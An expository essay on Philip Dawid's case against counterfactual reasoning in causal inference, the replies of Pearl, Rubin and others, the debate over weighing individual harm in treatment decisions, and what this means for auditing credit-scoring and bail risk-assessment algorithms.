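# Dawid's case against counterfactuals and the auditing of AI systems

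## Dawid's argument and the questions an auditor asks

Philip Dawid is a British statistician who works on causality, conditional independence and the use of statistics in court. Since 2000 he has argued for what he calls a decision-theoretic view of causality, in which a choice should rest only on the probabilities of outcomes under each available action. On this view, claims about what would have happened to the same individual if things had gone differently don't help with the choice. Most of the dispute has been about medicine. It also bears on AI, because auditors, who examine AI systems to find out how they behave and why, often explain a system's behaviour with the kind of claim Dawid distrusts.

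An auditor might ask whether a bank's statistical model for scoring loan applications turns people down for low income. This can be a question about applicants in general, such as what share of low earners the bank will refuse next year if it keeps using the model. The auditor can answer it by counting next year's refusals. It can also be a question about one person, such as whether the bank would have accepted a nurse it refused in March if she had earned more. No count of refusals can settle that, because March is over and she applied with the income she had.

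### Potential outcomes and three levels of question

Statisticians often put such questions in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes that one individual would have under each action. If Y(1) is how long a person's headache lasts when she takes aspirin, and Y(0) is how long it lasts when she does not, the individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). She either takes the aspirin or doesn't, so normally nobody can observe both outcomes. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between the two actions, over everyone or over people who share known features such as age. A randomised trial gives it directly, through a comparison of the mean outcomes of the aspirin group and the other group. Donald Rubin built the general theory of potential outcomes from the 1970s on, from ideas that Jerzy Neyman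 had used for farm trials.

A quantity is identifiable if the data one could collect, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. If it is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not determine it. The average effect is identifiable from a randomised trial, but the individual effect and how it varies from person to person generally are not.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about which things occur together, such as how often the bank has refused people on low incomes. Intervention questions are about what happens if somebody acts, such as how many people the bank would refuse if it dropped income from the form. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a settled case, such as the nurse's, if something had been different. Knowing everything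 at one level is not generally enough to answer questions at the next. To compute counterfactuals, Pearl uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and background noise. He infers the noise from what actually happened, changes the income, and solves the equations again with the same noise.

### The argument of 2000

In a 2022 interview, published as *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid recalled hearing Rubin present potential outcomes in London in the early 1970s and thinking it "absolutely the wrong way to go about things". He made his full case in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000). The paper starts from Holland's problem. Because we can never observe a counterfactual outcome, we can never check a modelling assumption about it, yet our conclusions may depend on that assumption.

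His recurring aspirin example shows how. Let Y be the logarithm of the time a headache lasts. Suppose Y(0) and Y(1) are normally distributed with means μ0 and μ1, the same variance σ², and correlation ρ. The individual effect then has mean μ1 − μ0 and variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). A large enough trial can estimate μ0, μ1 and σ² to any desired precision, but it provides no information about ρ, because ρ describes how Y(0) and Y(1) vary together and nobody ever observes both for the same person. Dawid (2014) wrote in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* that this dependence "can never be identified from data".

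In an invented example, μ0 is 4, μ1 is 3 and σ is 1, with time in minutes, so a typical headache lasts about 55 minutes without aspirin and 20 with it. If ρ is 1, aspirin shortens every headache by the same factor. If ρ is 0, about 24% of people would have a longer headache with aspirin than without. No trial of aspirin against no aspirin could distinguish between these two very different accounts of the drug.

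Dawid took this as a reason to drop the model. Liu (2008) recounts in *A Review of Causal Inference* that Dawid appealed to a rule he named Jeffreys's Law: if no observation could distinguish two models, they should lead to the same inferences. Potential-outcome models break this rule whenever someone uses them to make claims about individual effects.

Dawid also objected to the model's assumption that Y(0) and Y(1) both exist before anyone chooses a treatment. This requires a person's response to a treatment she never receives to be already a settled fact about her, "waiting only to be uncovered by suitable experimentation". Dawid called this fatalism. In his own account, how long a headache lasts after someone takes tablets can depend partly on chance, and there need be no fact about how long it would have lasted without them.

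Dawid's alternative is simple decision theory. The person with the headache has two probability distributions for Y, P1 if she takes aspirin and P0 if she does not. She gives each possible duration y a loss L(y), works out the expected loss under each distribution, and picks the action with the smaller one. Dawid calls it "trivial but fundamentally important" that only P0 and P1 enter this calculation, whatever the loss function is, so she does not need the correlation ρ. She can learn P1 from people like herself who took aspirin, and P0 from people like herself who did not. Dawid would therefore rename the whole field "assisted decision making", as he put it in a 2020 lecture, *Causal Inference Isn’t What You Think It Is*. In the lecture he defines the average effect as the difference between the means of the two distributions, which equals the mean of the individual differences that Rubin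 uses. Other summaries require more than P0 and P1. The average of the ratio Y(1)/Y(0), for instance, depends on the joint distribution of the two outcomes, so no trial can estimate it.

The mathematics of the decision step is correct, but it assumes that the loss depends only on the outcome that occurs. Someone may think it worse to harm a patient who would otherwise have recovered than to fail to save one who would have died anyway. That person's loss depends on Y(0) and Y(1) together, so P0 and P1 do not determine what they should do. Much of the later dispute is about whether anyone should have such a loss function.

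### Looking ahead and looking back

Dawid's argument applies to counterfactuals but not to hypotheticals. A hypothetical is a statement about what will happen if somebody takes an action not yet taken. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened to the same case if something already settled had been different. Dawid complained in the interview that even philosophers rarely keep the two apart. He gave the example of a conference called "Counterfactual prediction", which was about using data to forecast the results of a future action, a hypothetical question. The terminology matters in AI research too, where a paper with "counterfactual" in its title may be about either kind of statement.

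The companion distinction is between effects of causes, as in "I have a headache; will it help if I take aspirin?", and causes of effects, as in "My headache has gone; is it because I took aspirin?" Dawid's case against counterfactuals covers only the first kind of question. For the second, he conceded in the 2014 overview that some form of counterfactual logic "appears unavoidable", and he said in the interview, "But I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me." He called the study of causes of effects "Terra Incognita" and agreed with Shafer that it is essentially a search for responsibility.

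The concession does not make the answers easier to get. Suppose a person with the invented numbers above takes aspirin and her headache is gone in 7 minutes, so y is 2. Liu's formula for her expected individual effect is y − μ0 − ρ(y − μ1). If ρ is 1, the effect is −1, and her headache would have lasted 20 minutes without aspirin. If ρ is 0, the expected effect is −2, and the headache would typically have lasted 55 minutes. Neither her own record nor any number of trials can rule out either answer. Dawid thought that such questions would generally have an unambiguous answer only where an essentially deterministic theory of the process was available. No such theory exists for headaches, but one does for some software, which is one reason an argument about aspirin cannot simply be applied to AI.

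### The replies

Nine statisticians and other methodologists commented on the paper when it appeared. Pearl (2000) made the sharpest comment, in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*. He began by arguing that counterfactuals have empirical content. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different, and physicists test the law all the time although nobody can run two different currents through one resistor at the same moment. He called counterfactual claims "conversational shorthand for scientific predictions".

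On fatalism, he answered that the fixed background need not be a trait of the person. Let u stand for everything that might influence the result, before and after the treatment. For any given u, a yes-or-no outcome can depend on a yes-or-no treatment in only four ways: it is always good, always bad, good only with the treatment, or good only without it. Potential outcomes then just sort the possible values of u, and they don't imply that anyone's fate is fixed. This does remove the odd idea that a person carries within her the headaches she would have had under a different treatment. But it requires determinism, since chance becomes mere ignorance of u. Dawid answers that outside a fully determined system, u is "a somewhat imaginary quantity" that matches nothing one could measure.

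Pearl also argued that if conclusions about counterfactuals have no practical consequences, their reliance on uncheckable assumptions is harmless, and if they do have consequences, we can use those to check them. He applied this to the example of the headache that has gone. The probability that it would have stayed without aspirin, which lawyers and epidemiologists call a probability of causation, can be read as a prediction that people whom aspirin seems to have helped once should benefit more often than average at their next headache. Researchers can test this by following people through a series of headaches, provided that the people do not change in the meantime. Some of the assumptions can also be tested. For example, comparing experimental with non-experimental data can refute the assumption of monotonicity, which here means that aspirin never makes anyone's headache worse.

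This works well for headaches, but the experiment tests a hypothetical about the next headache, and Dawid doesn't object to those. Applying the result to the last headache requires assuming that the person stayed the same and that chance had no separate effect. The test is also impossible when the situation can't recur, as when a patient has died. The dilemma seems too simple as well, because a court that awards damages based on a guess about ρ makes a decision with great practical consequences, yet nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the award was right. Liu quotes Dawid's reply that such models make it all too easy to draw conclusions from "purely arbitrary and untestable choices", and that he would rather build on firmer ground.

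Pearl's case was stronger on usefulness. A pragmatic empiricist, he wrote, insists on testable questions but uses any theory that helps to answer them, while a dogmatic one bans untestable terms from the reasoning too, which is like banning division for fear of dividing by zero. He pointed out that the main results of the preceding two decades of causal inference could have been found without counterfactuals but were not. One of his examples was a set of limits he and Alexander Balke had derived on the effect of a treatment in trials where some patients do not take what they are given. Dawid accepted these limits as meaningful. Pearl observed that the probabilities that reach them describe patients whose behaviour is fixed in advance, such as those who comply and those who never take the treatment, and he concluded that causal analysis cannot escape counterfactuals even when it sets out to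 avoid them. In 2003 Dawid published a derivation that does not assume fixed behaviour, which showed that the limits did not need counterfactuals, although Balke and Pearl had used them to find the limits first.

Another objection was that real decisions nearly always start from observations that the decision itself could change, such as a patient's symptoms, and that Dawid's approach could not handle these without a detailed model of how things unfold over time. Dawid has since supplied such models. They cover treatments given in sequence, each chosen based on how the patient responded to the last, and they compare the distributions of outcomes under different strategies.

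Other commentators argued about philosophy. George Casella and Stephen Schwartz saw Dawid's position as a revival of logical positivism, which philosophers had given up. Dawid replied that he hoped readers would judge his arguments on their merits and not by fashion. Glenn Shafer agreed with Dawid that people should assign probabilities only to things they could in principle observe, though he accepted counterfactual variables as a mathematical convenience.

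Rubin was also among the commentators, and perhaps the best argument for his approach is a case he and Holland worked through in 1983, which Liu retells. A university wants to know how its dining-hall diet affects the weight of men and women. Average weight in each group is the same in June as in September. One statistician concludes that the diet did nothing. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September, finds the men heavier in June, and concludes that the diet affects the sexes differently. When Holland and Rubin wrote down the potential outcomes, they saw that no student had eaten any other diet, and that each statistician had assumed, without saying so, a different value for what the students would have weighed on one. Potential outcomes exposed an untestable assumption in this case, whereas Dawid accuses them of hiding such assumptions. A blog post from the political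 scientists' camp, *More on Pearl’s and Rubin’s frameworks for causal inference*, reports the same benefit in research on the electoral advantage of incumbents, where the notation ended a confusion between the quantity people wanted and the formulas they used to estimate it.

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland also took part in the discussion. In 1988 they had warned of conceptual problems in attributable fractions, which state what share of a disease is due to an exposure. Robins therefore knew that retrospective claims could be problematic, and he took up the argument again when Dawid rebuilt his theory.

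### The foundations of 2021

The early papers mostly assumed that data from elsewhere could stand in for a decision-maker's own forecasts. Dawid's *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), a preprint published the next year in the *Journal of Causal Inference*, sets out when they can. Dawid uses a regime indicator to record whether someone imposed the treatment, prevented it, or did not intervene. Data usually come from the regime without intervention, but the decision is between the other two. To connect them, Dawid adds a variable for the treatment a person was headed for before anyone intervened. If people headed for treatment are sicker than the rest, their results are a poor guide to what treatment would do for others. The observed results can serve as forecasts if, in both regimes with intervention, the outcome does not depend on the treatment the person was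 headed for, a condition statisticians call ignorability.

The paper also matches the two languages term by term. The distribution of Y(1) alone corresponds to Dawid's P1, but he writes "no parallel" for the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1).

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, called the new theory "a marked advance", chiefly because of the added variable. They use a story to show why the earlier version needed it. A maker of food supplements finds that regular users have lower cholesterol, and hires a firm to confirm this in a randomised trial. The firm wants repeat business, so it tampers with the measuring software until the trial agrees with the earlier finding. Dawid's earlier criterion required only that the distributions match, so the supplement would count as a cause of lower cholesterol. The added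 variable makes it possible to express the fraud, because within the trial the outcome will still depend on who would have taken the supplement anyway.

Richardson and Robins's objections are mostly technical. For instance, Dawid's scheme has three variables for treatment where two would do, and one of his proofs relies on an independence assumption that is not as harmless as he says, though they show that his conclusion still holds. Once they remove the surplus variable, the theory has the same structure as their own graphs of potential outcomes. Those graphs are deliberately "single world", meaning that no assumption in them links what happens to a person under one treatment with what happens to the same person under another. Richardson and Robins share Dawid's suspicion of Pearl on this point. They write that users of structural causal models commonly assume independent noise terms, and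 that this assumption is untestable and allows people to calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could yield.

So the remaining disagreements about the effects of causes are mostly about notation and taste. The substantive disagreement is about statements that compare two potential outcomes for the same individual.

### What an audit has to decide

Liu describes an exception that Holland had noted to his own problem. If it makes no difference when a treatment is applied, and an earlier treatment leaves no trace, one can try both treatments on the same unit and observe both results. A frozen copy of a credit-scoring model meets these conditions, unlike a headache patient. The auditor can enter the nurse's application again with a higher income and read off the score. This establishes what the model would have put out, but not whether a nurse with a higher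 income would have had the same debts, or whether the loan officer would have followed the score.

Systems that draw random numbers, as chatbots usually do, bring back a version of the old difficulty. In a re-run, the auditor gives the system the same or an edited input with fresh random draws, and many re-runs yield a distribution, like Dawid's P0 and P1. A same-noise counterfactual is the output the system would give for an edited input with the random draws of the original run. In the aspirin example, this corresponds to changing the treatment while holding the noise fixed, which Dawid points out has no counterpart in his theory. The noise is a mathematical fiction for a patient, but for a program it may be a number recorded in a log file.

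How much this matters depends on what the audit is for. A company or regulator deciding whether to release a system needs forecasts of what will happen if the system is released and if it is not, so Dawid's argument applies as it stands. It applies in much the same way to repair. Engineers look back at particular failures for ideas about what to fix, but they judge a fix by comparing how the system would perform from now on with and without it.

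Explanation is harder to place because people want it for different reasons. A nurse who asks why the bank refused her may want to know what to change before she applies again, which requires a hypothetical about her next application. Or she may want to know whether the bank treated her wrongly when it refused her in March. Lenders can answer both questions with a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which change to the input would have changed the model's output, so it is easy to miss that the same statement is being used for two purposes. In the interview, Dawid named as a possible danger the idea that fairness in algorithms needs a counterfactual understanding.

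If the bank's model had a fault, the compensation the bank owes the nurse depends on whether she would have got the loan without that fault. A forecast about future applicants is at best evidence about this. Assigning blame after an AI system has done damage also requires finding out what caused it, such as the training, the instructions, or people who failed to secure the system. Both are questions about the causes of effects. Dawid grants that the counterfactual question is a proper one in such cases, but doubts that anyone can answer it without knowing the mechanism.

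## Whether to treat a patient: the dispute between Pearl and Dawid

In 2022 Pearl and his colleague Scott Mueller proposed that doctors should consider individual effects as well as average ones. A drug that saves more people than it kills has a positive average effect, but Mueller and Pearl (2023) argued in *Personalized decision making* that a patient has good reason to ask how many it kills. Dawid and the medical statistician Stephen Senn (2023) replied in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, calling the proposal "dangerously misguided" and urging doctors not to use it.

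Both sides argue about the same invented example. A disease kills everyone who does not recover from it. In a randomised trial of a new drug, 49% of patients recover with the drug and 21% without it, so the average effect is 28 percentage points. On the decision-theoretic view, a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient can advise her from these results. She should take the drug, unless its price or side effects matter more to her than a 28-point increase in her chance of survival.

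### The table with one free number

Potential outcomes also raise the question of how many patients belong to each of the four types that Pearl described in his reply to Dawid. The probability of benefit is the share who would recover only with the drug. The probability of harm, labeled h in the table below, is the share who would recover only without it.

| | Would recover without the drug | Would die without the drug | Total |
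|---|---|---|---|
| **Would recover with the drug** | 0.21 − h | 0.28 + h | 0.49 |
| **Would die with the drug** | h | 0.51 − h | 0.51 |
| **Total** | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1 |

The trial supplies all the totals but not h, the proportion of patients who would recover without the drug but die with it, because no patient was in both arms. Given h, the other proportions follow by subtraction. Of the 0.21 who would recover without the drug, 0.21 − h would also recover with it. Since 0.49 would recover with the drug, 0.49 − (0.21 − h), or 0.28 + h, would recover only with it.

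No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.21, and the probability of benefit lies between 0.28 and 0.49. The difference between benefit and harm is always 0.28, the average effect. If h is 0, the drug saves 28 patients in every 100 and kills nobody. If h is 0.21, it saves 49 and kills 21. In both cases 49 of every 100 treated patients recover, and we could not distinguish the two cases by running a larger trial of the same kind. The free number h plays the same role as the correlation ρ in the aspirin example.

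### What patients' own choices add

Mueller and Pearl's main idea is that a second source of data can narrow these limits. In their example, the trial gives almost identical results for men and women. After the drug goes on sale, a survey records who chooses to take it and who recovers.

| | Recover if all take it (trial) | Recover if none take it (trial) | Choose the drug (survey) | Recover among choosers | Recover among avoiders | Recover overall (survey) |
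|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 49% | 21% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| **Women** | 48.9% | 21% | 70% | 27% | 70% | 39.9% |

If the drug harmed no men, no pattern of use could do better than giving it to all of them. But 70% of men recover when they choose for themselves, compared with 49% when all of them are given the drug. The extra 21 points must come from men who avoided the drug and whom it would have killed, so h is at least 0.21. The trial had already shown that h is at most 0.21, so for men h is exactly 0.21 and the probability of benefit is 0.49.

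For women the same data lead to the opposite result. Women who chose the drug and recovered make up 18.9% of all women (27% of 70%). In the trial 48.9% recovered with the drug, so the other 30 points must come from women who would avoid the drug if given the choice. Only 30% of women avoid it, so all of them would have recovered with it, and it would have harmed none of them. Women who avoided the drug and recovered make up 21% of all women, which equals the trial's recovery rate without the drug. So no woman who chose the drug would have recovered without it, which means it harmed none of them either. For women h is therefore 0, and the probability of benefit is 0.279.

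The survey is useful here because people who choose a drug differ from people who avoid it, which is usually why statisticians distrust such surveys. Mueller and Pearl write that people's whims can be proxies for hidden factors that also affect how they respond to the drug. They conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a real decision. They admit that they "concocted" the numbers so that the limits would meet at a single point. With most data, the limits would only become narrower.

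### The case for caring about harm

Mueller and Pearl begin their case with a drug trial in which 10% of patients die in each arm, so the drug has no average effect on deaths. It may not affect anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If the drug also relieves pain, they say, everyone would accept it in the first case. In the second, they say, it would deter patients who can manage without pain relief and attract those suffering so badly that they would risk death for a chance of recovery.

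For both drugs, the patient's risk of dying is 10% whether she takes the drug or refuses it, so refusing means giving up the pain relief without being any safer. A frightened patient may still prefer to die of the disease rather than of the treatment, and people do have such preferences, but the example gives no independent reason to have them.

Mueller and Pearl also point out that people hold different beliefs about themselves. Someone whose relative took the drug and recovered may think she is safe, and someone whose cousin died after taking it may refuse it. Reasoning this way is sensible, but Dawid's patient can do it too, by asking how people with her family history fare with and without the drug.

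Their argument from research is better. If doctors knew that the drug would kill 21% of men, they would have a strong reason to look for a marker, such as a gene, that identifies those men in advance. Doctors could then raise the recovery rate among men from 49% to 70% by withholding the drug from those with the marker. The average effect of 28 points does not show that so large an improvement is possible.

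### Counting harm three times

Mueller and Pearl let each patient decide how much weight to give harm. Suppose a doctor counts harm three times as much as benefit. For a man, the drug's benefit minus its weighted harm is 0.49 − 3 × 0.21, or −0.14. Because this score is negative, the doctor withholds the drug to avoid harm. As a result, 21% of men recover instead of 49%, so 28 more out of every 100 die.

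If harm has weight λ, the score is (0.28 + h) − λh, or 0.28 − (λ − 1)h. When λ is 1, the score is just the average effect, 0.28. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, therefore see Mueller and Pearl's rule as a generalisation of the standard one. With any other weight, the score depends on h. If λ is 3, for example, the rule favours treatment only when h is below 0.14. The trial data allow values of h on both sides of 0.14, so a doctor with only those data can't use the rule to decide whether to treat.

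The weighting also makes the advice depend on what counts as the action. Suppose all the men already take the drug and a doctor considers stopping it. Stopping would save 21% of them and kill 49%, so a doctor who gives harm three times the weight of benefit will continue the drug. The same doctor would refuse to start it, even though the men and the drug are the same in both cases.

Dawid's old complaint about fatalism also applies to the table. Mueller and Pearl define an individual by so many characteristics, known and unknown, that the response becomes "a deterministic function of the treatment". If chance also affects who recovers, h may describe nothing, even though a patient's life can depend on the value a doctor gives it.

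The assumptions are also hard to meet in practice. To combine the trial with the survey, one must assume that both draw on the same population, and that a man does equally well whether he chooses the drug or a researcher assigns it to him. Mueller and Pearl concede in a footnote that clinical experts rarely rely on these assumptions. Taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that can affect the outcome, and trials admit patients by strict health criteria. Trialists therefore normally report only the difference between the two arms, which is all a doctor needs on the decision-theoretic view.

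### Two definitions of harm

In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud (2023) try to identify what the two sides disagree about by distinguishing two definitions of harm. A treatment does counterfactual harm if it leaves a patient worse off than she would have been without it. It does interventionist harm if a doctor gives it even though patients with the same known features do worse on average with it than without it. The interventionist definition fits the decision-theoretic view because an experiment can provide all the information it requires.

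Doctors often quote the maxim "first, do no harm", and some statisticians take it to mean that counterfactual harm should get extra weight. Sarvet and Stensrud doubt this. When a trial finds two treatments equally good, medical ethics allows a doctor to give either, even though some patients would have done better on the other. They also note that withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to someone it would save. Anyone who weighs these differently must think that killing a patient by treatment is worse than letting one die.

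Sarvet and Stensrud argue that a policy-maker who only wants to minimise deaths can pick whichever policy achieves that, while one who also wants to limit counterfactual harm sometimes has to reject that policy, so "in general, more people will die". A defender of the counterfactual approach can answer that not all deaths are equally bad. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that patients almost never find out what would have happened to them under the other treatment decision, so nobody can check afterwards whether the policy achieved its aim. They say they promote neither approach, though most of their arguments count against the counterfactual one.

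Sarvet and Stensrud are less convincing on the law. American malpractice courts ask whether a patient would have escaped injury "but for" the doctor's act, which sounds counterfactual. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that if liability requires certainty, a court needs only two ordinary forecasts, that the patient was sure to live without the treatment and that she was sure to die with it. But civil courts usually ask only whether the act more likely than not caused the injury, and the answer to that depends on h. For a trial patient who died after taking the drug, the probability that she would have lived without it is h divided by 0.51. The trial data are consistent with any value of this probability from 0 to 41%.

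### The reply and the rejoinder

Mueller and Pearl replied that a counterfactual approach "is vital for effective decision-making policies". They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which engineers use to get results about real quantities. Their main evidence was again the example of the men, in which the trial shows that the drug helps but the counterfactual analysis shows that it kills 21% of those who take it.

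Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answered that this comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl had used the survey in the counterfactual analysis but not in the interventionist one. The survey shows whether each man wants the drug, which a doctor can also find out by asking the patient before deciding.

With this information, an interventionist can find the average effect for each group by subtraction. Men who want the drug and recover with it make up 49% of all men. This equals the recovery rate in the treated arm of the trial, so no man who avoids the drug would have recovered with it. Men who avoid the drug and recover make up 21% of all men, which equals the recovery rate in the untreated arm, so no man who wants the drug would have recovered without it. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 70 points among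 men who want it and lowers it by 70 points among men who don't.

A doctor who gives the drug only to men who want it will see 70% of them recover. Mueller and Pearl hoped to reach this rate by finding a marker, but their data already contained one, which is whether a man wants the drug. The argument over how much weight to give harm doesn't affect the advice in this example, because the drug cannot harm a man who wants it and cannot help a man who doesn't.

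Sarvet and Stensrud then prove that this holds generally. Trial data alone imply some counterfactual harm exactly when they imply that the treatment makes people worse off on average. With survey data added, the combined data imply some counterfactual harm exactly when they imply that the treatment makes at least one group worse off on average, either those who would choose it or those who would avoid it. This is because the survey can raise the lower limit on counterfactual harm only if the treatment helps one of these groups and hurts the other, and the interventionist can see that harm too.

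The proof assumes a treatment and an outcome with two values each, and a properly randomised trial. It also assumes that people outside the trial get the treatment they intend to take, and that people who receive a treatment do as well on average as they would if someone had assigned it to them. Finally, people in the trial must not differ from those outside it in their potential outcomes or in what they would choose. Mueller and Pearl need much the same assumptions, so they have little ground to object to them, but the doubts about combining trials with surveys apply to both analyses. A doctor who wants to use the result must also assume that future patients will choose as past ones did, which may not hold once patients hear about the findings.

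The theorem is about detecting harm. It does not show that the two sides will always choose the same treatment, because they may still weigh harm differently, nor does it determine the value of h. Sarvet and Stensrud cite a result from Dawid and Senn that a trial alone determines h only if everyone or no one recovers in one of its arms, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs". When the survey is added, this must hold separately among choosers and among avoiders. It does in the example, where the men who avoid the drug would all have died with it and the men who choose it would all have died without it, but real patients' choices are seldom this accurate.

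### Later work on doctors and on several treatments

The limits on h have a use that Dawid could accept. If a doctor gave the drug to everyone except those it would kill, her patients' recovery rate would be 0.49 + h, so h is the most that any doctor's judgement could add to the recovery rate from treating everyone. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, read the limits this way, as limits on how well a doctor's patients could do.

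They also ask how often a patient will meet a doctor who does at least as well as treating everyone. Suppose that treating everyone raises the average outcome by 25 points compared with treating no one, and that ordinary care raises it by 5. Then at most 20% (5/25) of consultations are with such a doctor. This assumes that no doctor does worse than treating no one, and that doctors who treat more readily see the same mix of patients as other doctors. A patient whose doctor advises against the option that did better in the trial would need good evidence that this doctor is unusually skilled to follow that advice.

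Counterfactual harm has a new problem when there are more than two outcomes and more than two treatments. In *Counterfactual harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2026) give an example with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensive drug resistance, less extensive drug resistance, continued latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without them.

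| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1/6 die | 5/6 keep the latent infection |
| **Strong antibiotics** | 1/2 develop extensive resistance | 1/2 recover with side effects |
| **Weak antibiotics** | 5/6 develop lesser resistance | 1/6 recover without side effects |

Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between 1/2 and 2/3 would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet between 2/3 and 5/6 would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

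This happens because the rule counts how many patients do better and ignores how much better they do, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. A decision-maker who gives each outcome a numerical value and compares averages can't rank the treatments in a circle. But she has to choose the values, and Sawant and Stensrud show that suitable values can put the three treatments in any order. They designed the example to produce the circle, so it does not show how often doctors would meet one. When there are only two possible outcomes, and benefit and harm have equal weight, the problem does not arise, and the counterfactual rule gives the same advice as the average effect.

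### The exception for deterministic systems

The dispute disappears in the special case where a system is fully deterministic and someone understands it fully, so that a case's known features determine its outcome under each action. All cases with the same features then respond in the same way, so the average effect given those features equals the individual effect.

In the table, each recovery probability becomes 0 or 1, and one cell contains everybody, so h can have only one value. If a patient's features show that she would live without the drug and die with it, she should refuse it, and any positive weights for benefit and harm lead to the same advice. Mueller and Pearl hope that research will keep narrowing the relevant features until doctors can predict a drug's effect on an individual with certainty, but medicine is far from this for most diseases.

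A stored AI model can come much closer, as the credit-scoring example showed. Its output depends on its parameters (the numbers set during training), the input, the software settings and any random draws, and its developer can keep a record of all of these. An auditor with that record can run the model to obtain both potential outcomes for the same case, without a theory of why it responds as it does. A doctor with a complete theory of the disease could likewise work out both outcomes for a patient.

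The match is not perfect. Computers that split a calculation among many processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences can change the output. Developers retire models and often do not save the random draws. If a model searched the web or exchanged messages with a person while it worked, its output also depended on things outside the record, which the auditor may be unable to rerun.

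## A risk score for bail decisions: judging an algorithm by the harm it causes

The Public Safety Assessment is a formula that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges deciding whether to release someone who has just been arrested. It uses the person's age and criminal record to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. As with the credit-scoring model, an auditor can re-run the assessment on an altered record and see exactly how the result changes. But any harm the score causes depends on what judges and defendants do, and an auditor can't re-run a case to see what they would have done with a different score.

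### The Dane County experiment

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing can release a defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or demand cash bail, which some defendants can't pay. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment on the risk scores used there. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival and prosecutors could not influence them, so which cases came with a printout was effectively random. The first year produced 1,891 cases, which the researchers followed for twelve months.

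| | Judge saw the score | Judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 948 | 943 |
| **Signature bond, no new crime** | 53.1% | 52.4% |
| **Signature bond, new crime** | 21.3% | 22.4% |
| **All signature bonds** | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| **All new crimes, with or without bail** | 27.3% | 28.0% |

This comparison shows almost no effect, and it gives a county most of what it needs to decide whether to keep the score. Imai and colleagues also wanted to know whether the score led to better decisions. They couldn't tell from crime figures whether a judge had demanded bail from people who would have caused no trouble without it, so they sorted defendants by their potential outcomes. Safe defendants would commit no new crime whatever the judge decided, preventable ones would commit one only if released, and risky ones would commit one either way. A useful score should make judges stricter with preventable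 defendants and more lenient with safe ones.

Nobody can see which type a defendant is, so the researchers needed two assumptions to estimate the shares. The first was monotonicity, which here means that bail never causes a crime. This corresponds to setting the probability of harm, h, to zero in the drug example. The preventable share is then the crime rate among released defendants minus the rate among similar defendants who got bail. The second assumption was that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the judge's decision was unrelated to how they would behave. This is doubtful, because lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, and the researchers had no record of it. When the researchers allowed for such hidden information, the results stayed much the same, though those for women became very uncertain.

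For missed court dates, they estimated that 67% of defendants were safe, 13% were preventable with bail of some size, and 20% were risky. The score had little overall effect on how judges treated any of these types. There were hints that the score made judges more lenient with women at every level of risk and harsher with the riskier men, although the formula doesn't use gender.

Imai and colleagues also asked when bail is worth demanding. Let c₀ be the harm of a missed court date and c₁ the harm of needless bail, on a scale where preventing a missed date with no more severity than necessary has a value of 1. With two options, bail is the better choice for a group only if (1 + c₀) times its preventable share exceeds c₁ times its safe share. If those shares are 13% and 67% and c₁ is 1, c₀ must exceed about 4.2. They concluded that the formula's recommendations may be too severe unless a county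 considers what released defendants might do very harmful.

### Later analyses of the trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, needed fewer assumptions because they considered only what defendants would do if released. They counted it as an error to release someone who then offends or to demand bail from someone who would not have offended. Nobody observes the second kind of error directly. But because of the random assignment, the share of defendants who would not offend if released is the same in both groups, apart from chance. If judges in one group release more of these people, they must be demanding bail from fewer of them.

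In the first-year figures above, releases followed by no crime were 0.7 percentage points more common when judges saw the score, so needless bail was 0.7 points less common. Releases followed by a new crime were 1.1 points less common. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy on any outcome. Automatically following the formula's recommendations would have been less accurate than the judges' decisions, mainly because it would have imposed more needless bail. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have reduced accuracy.

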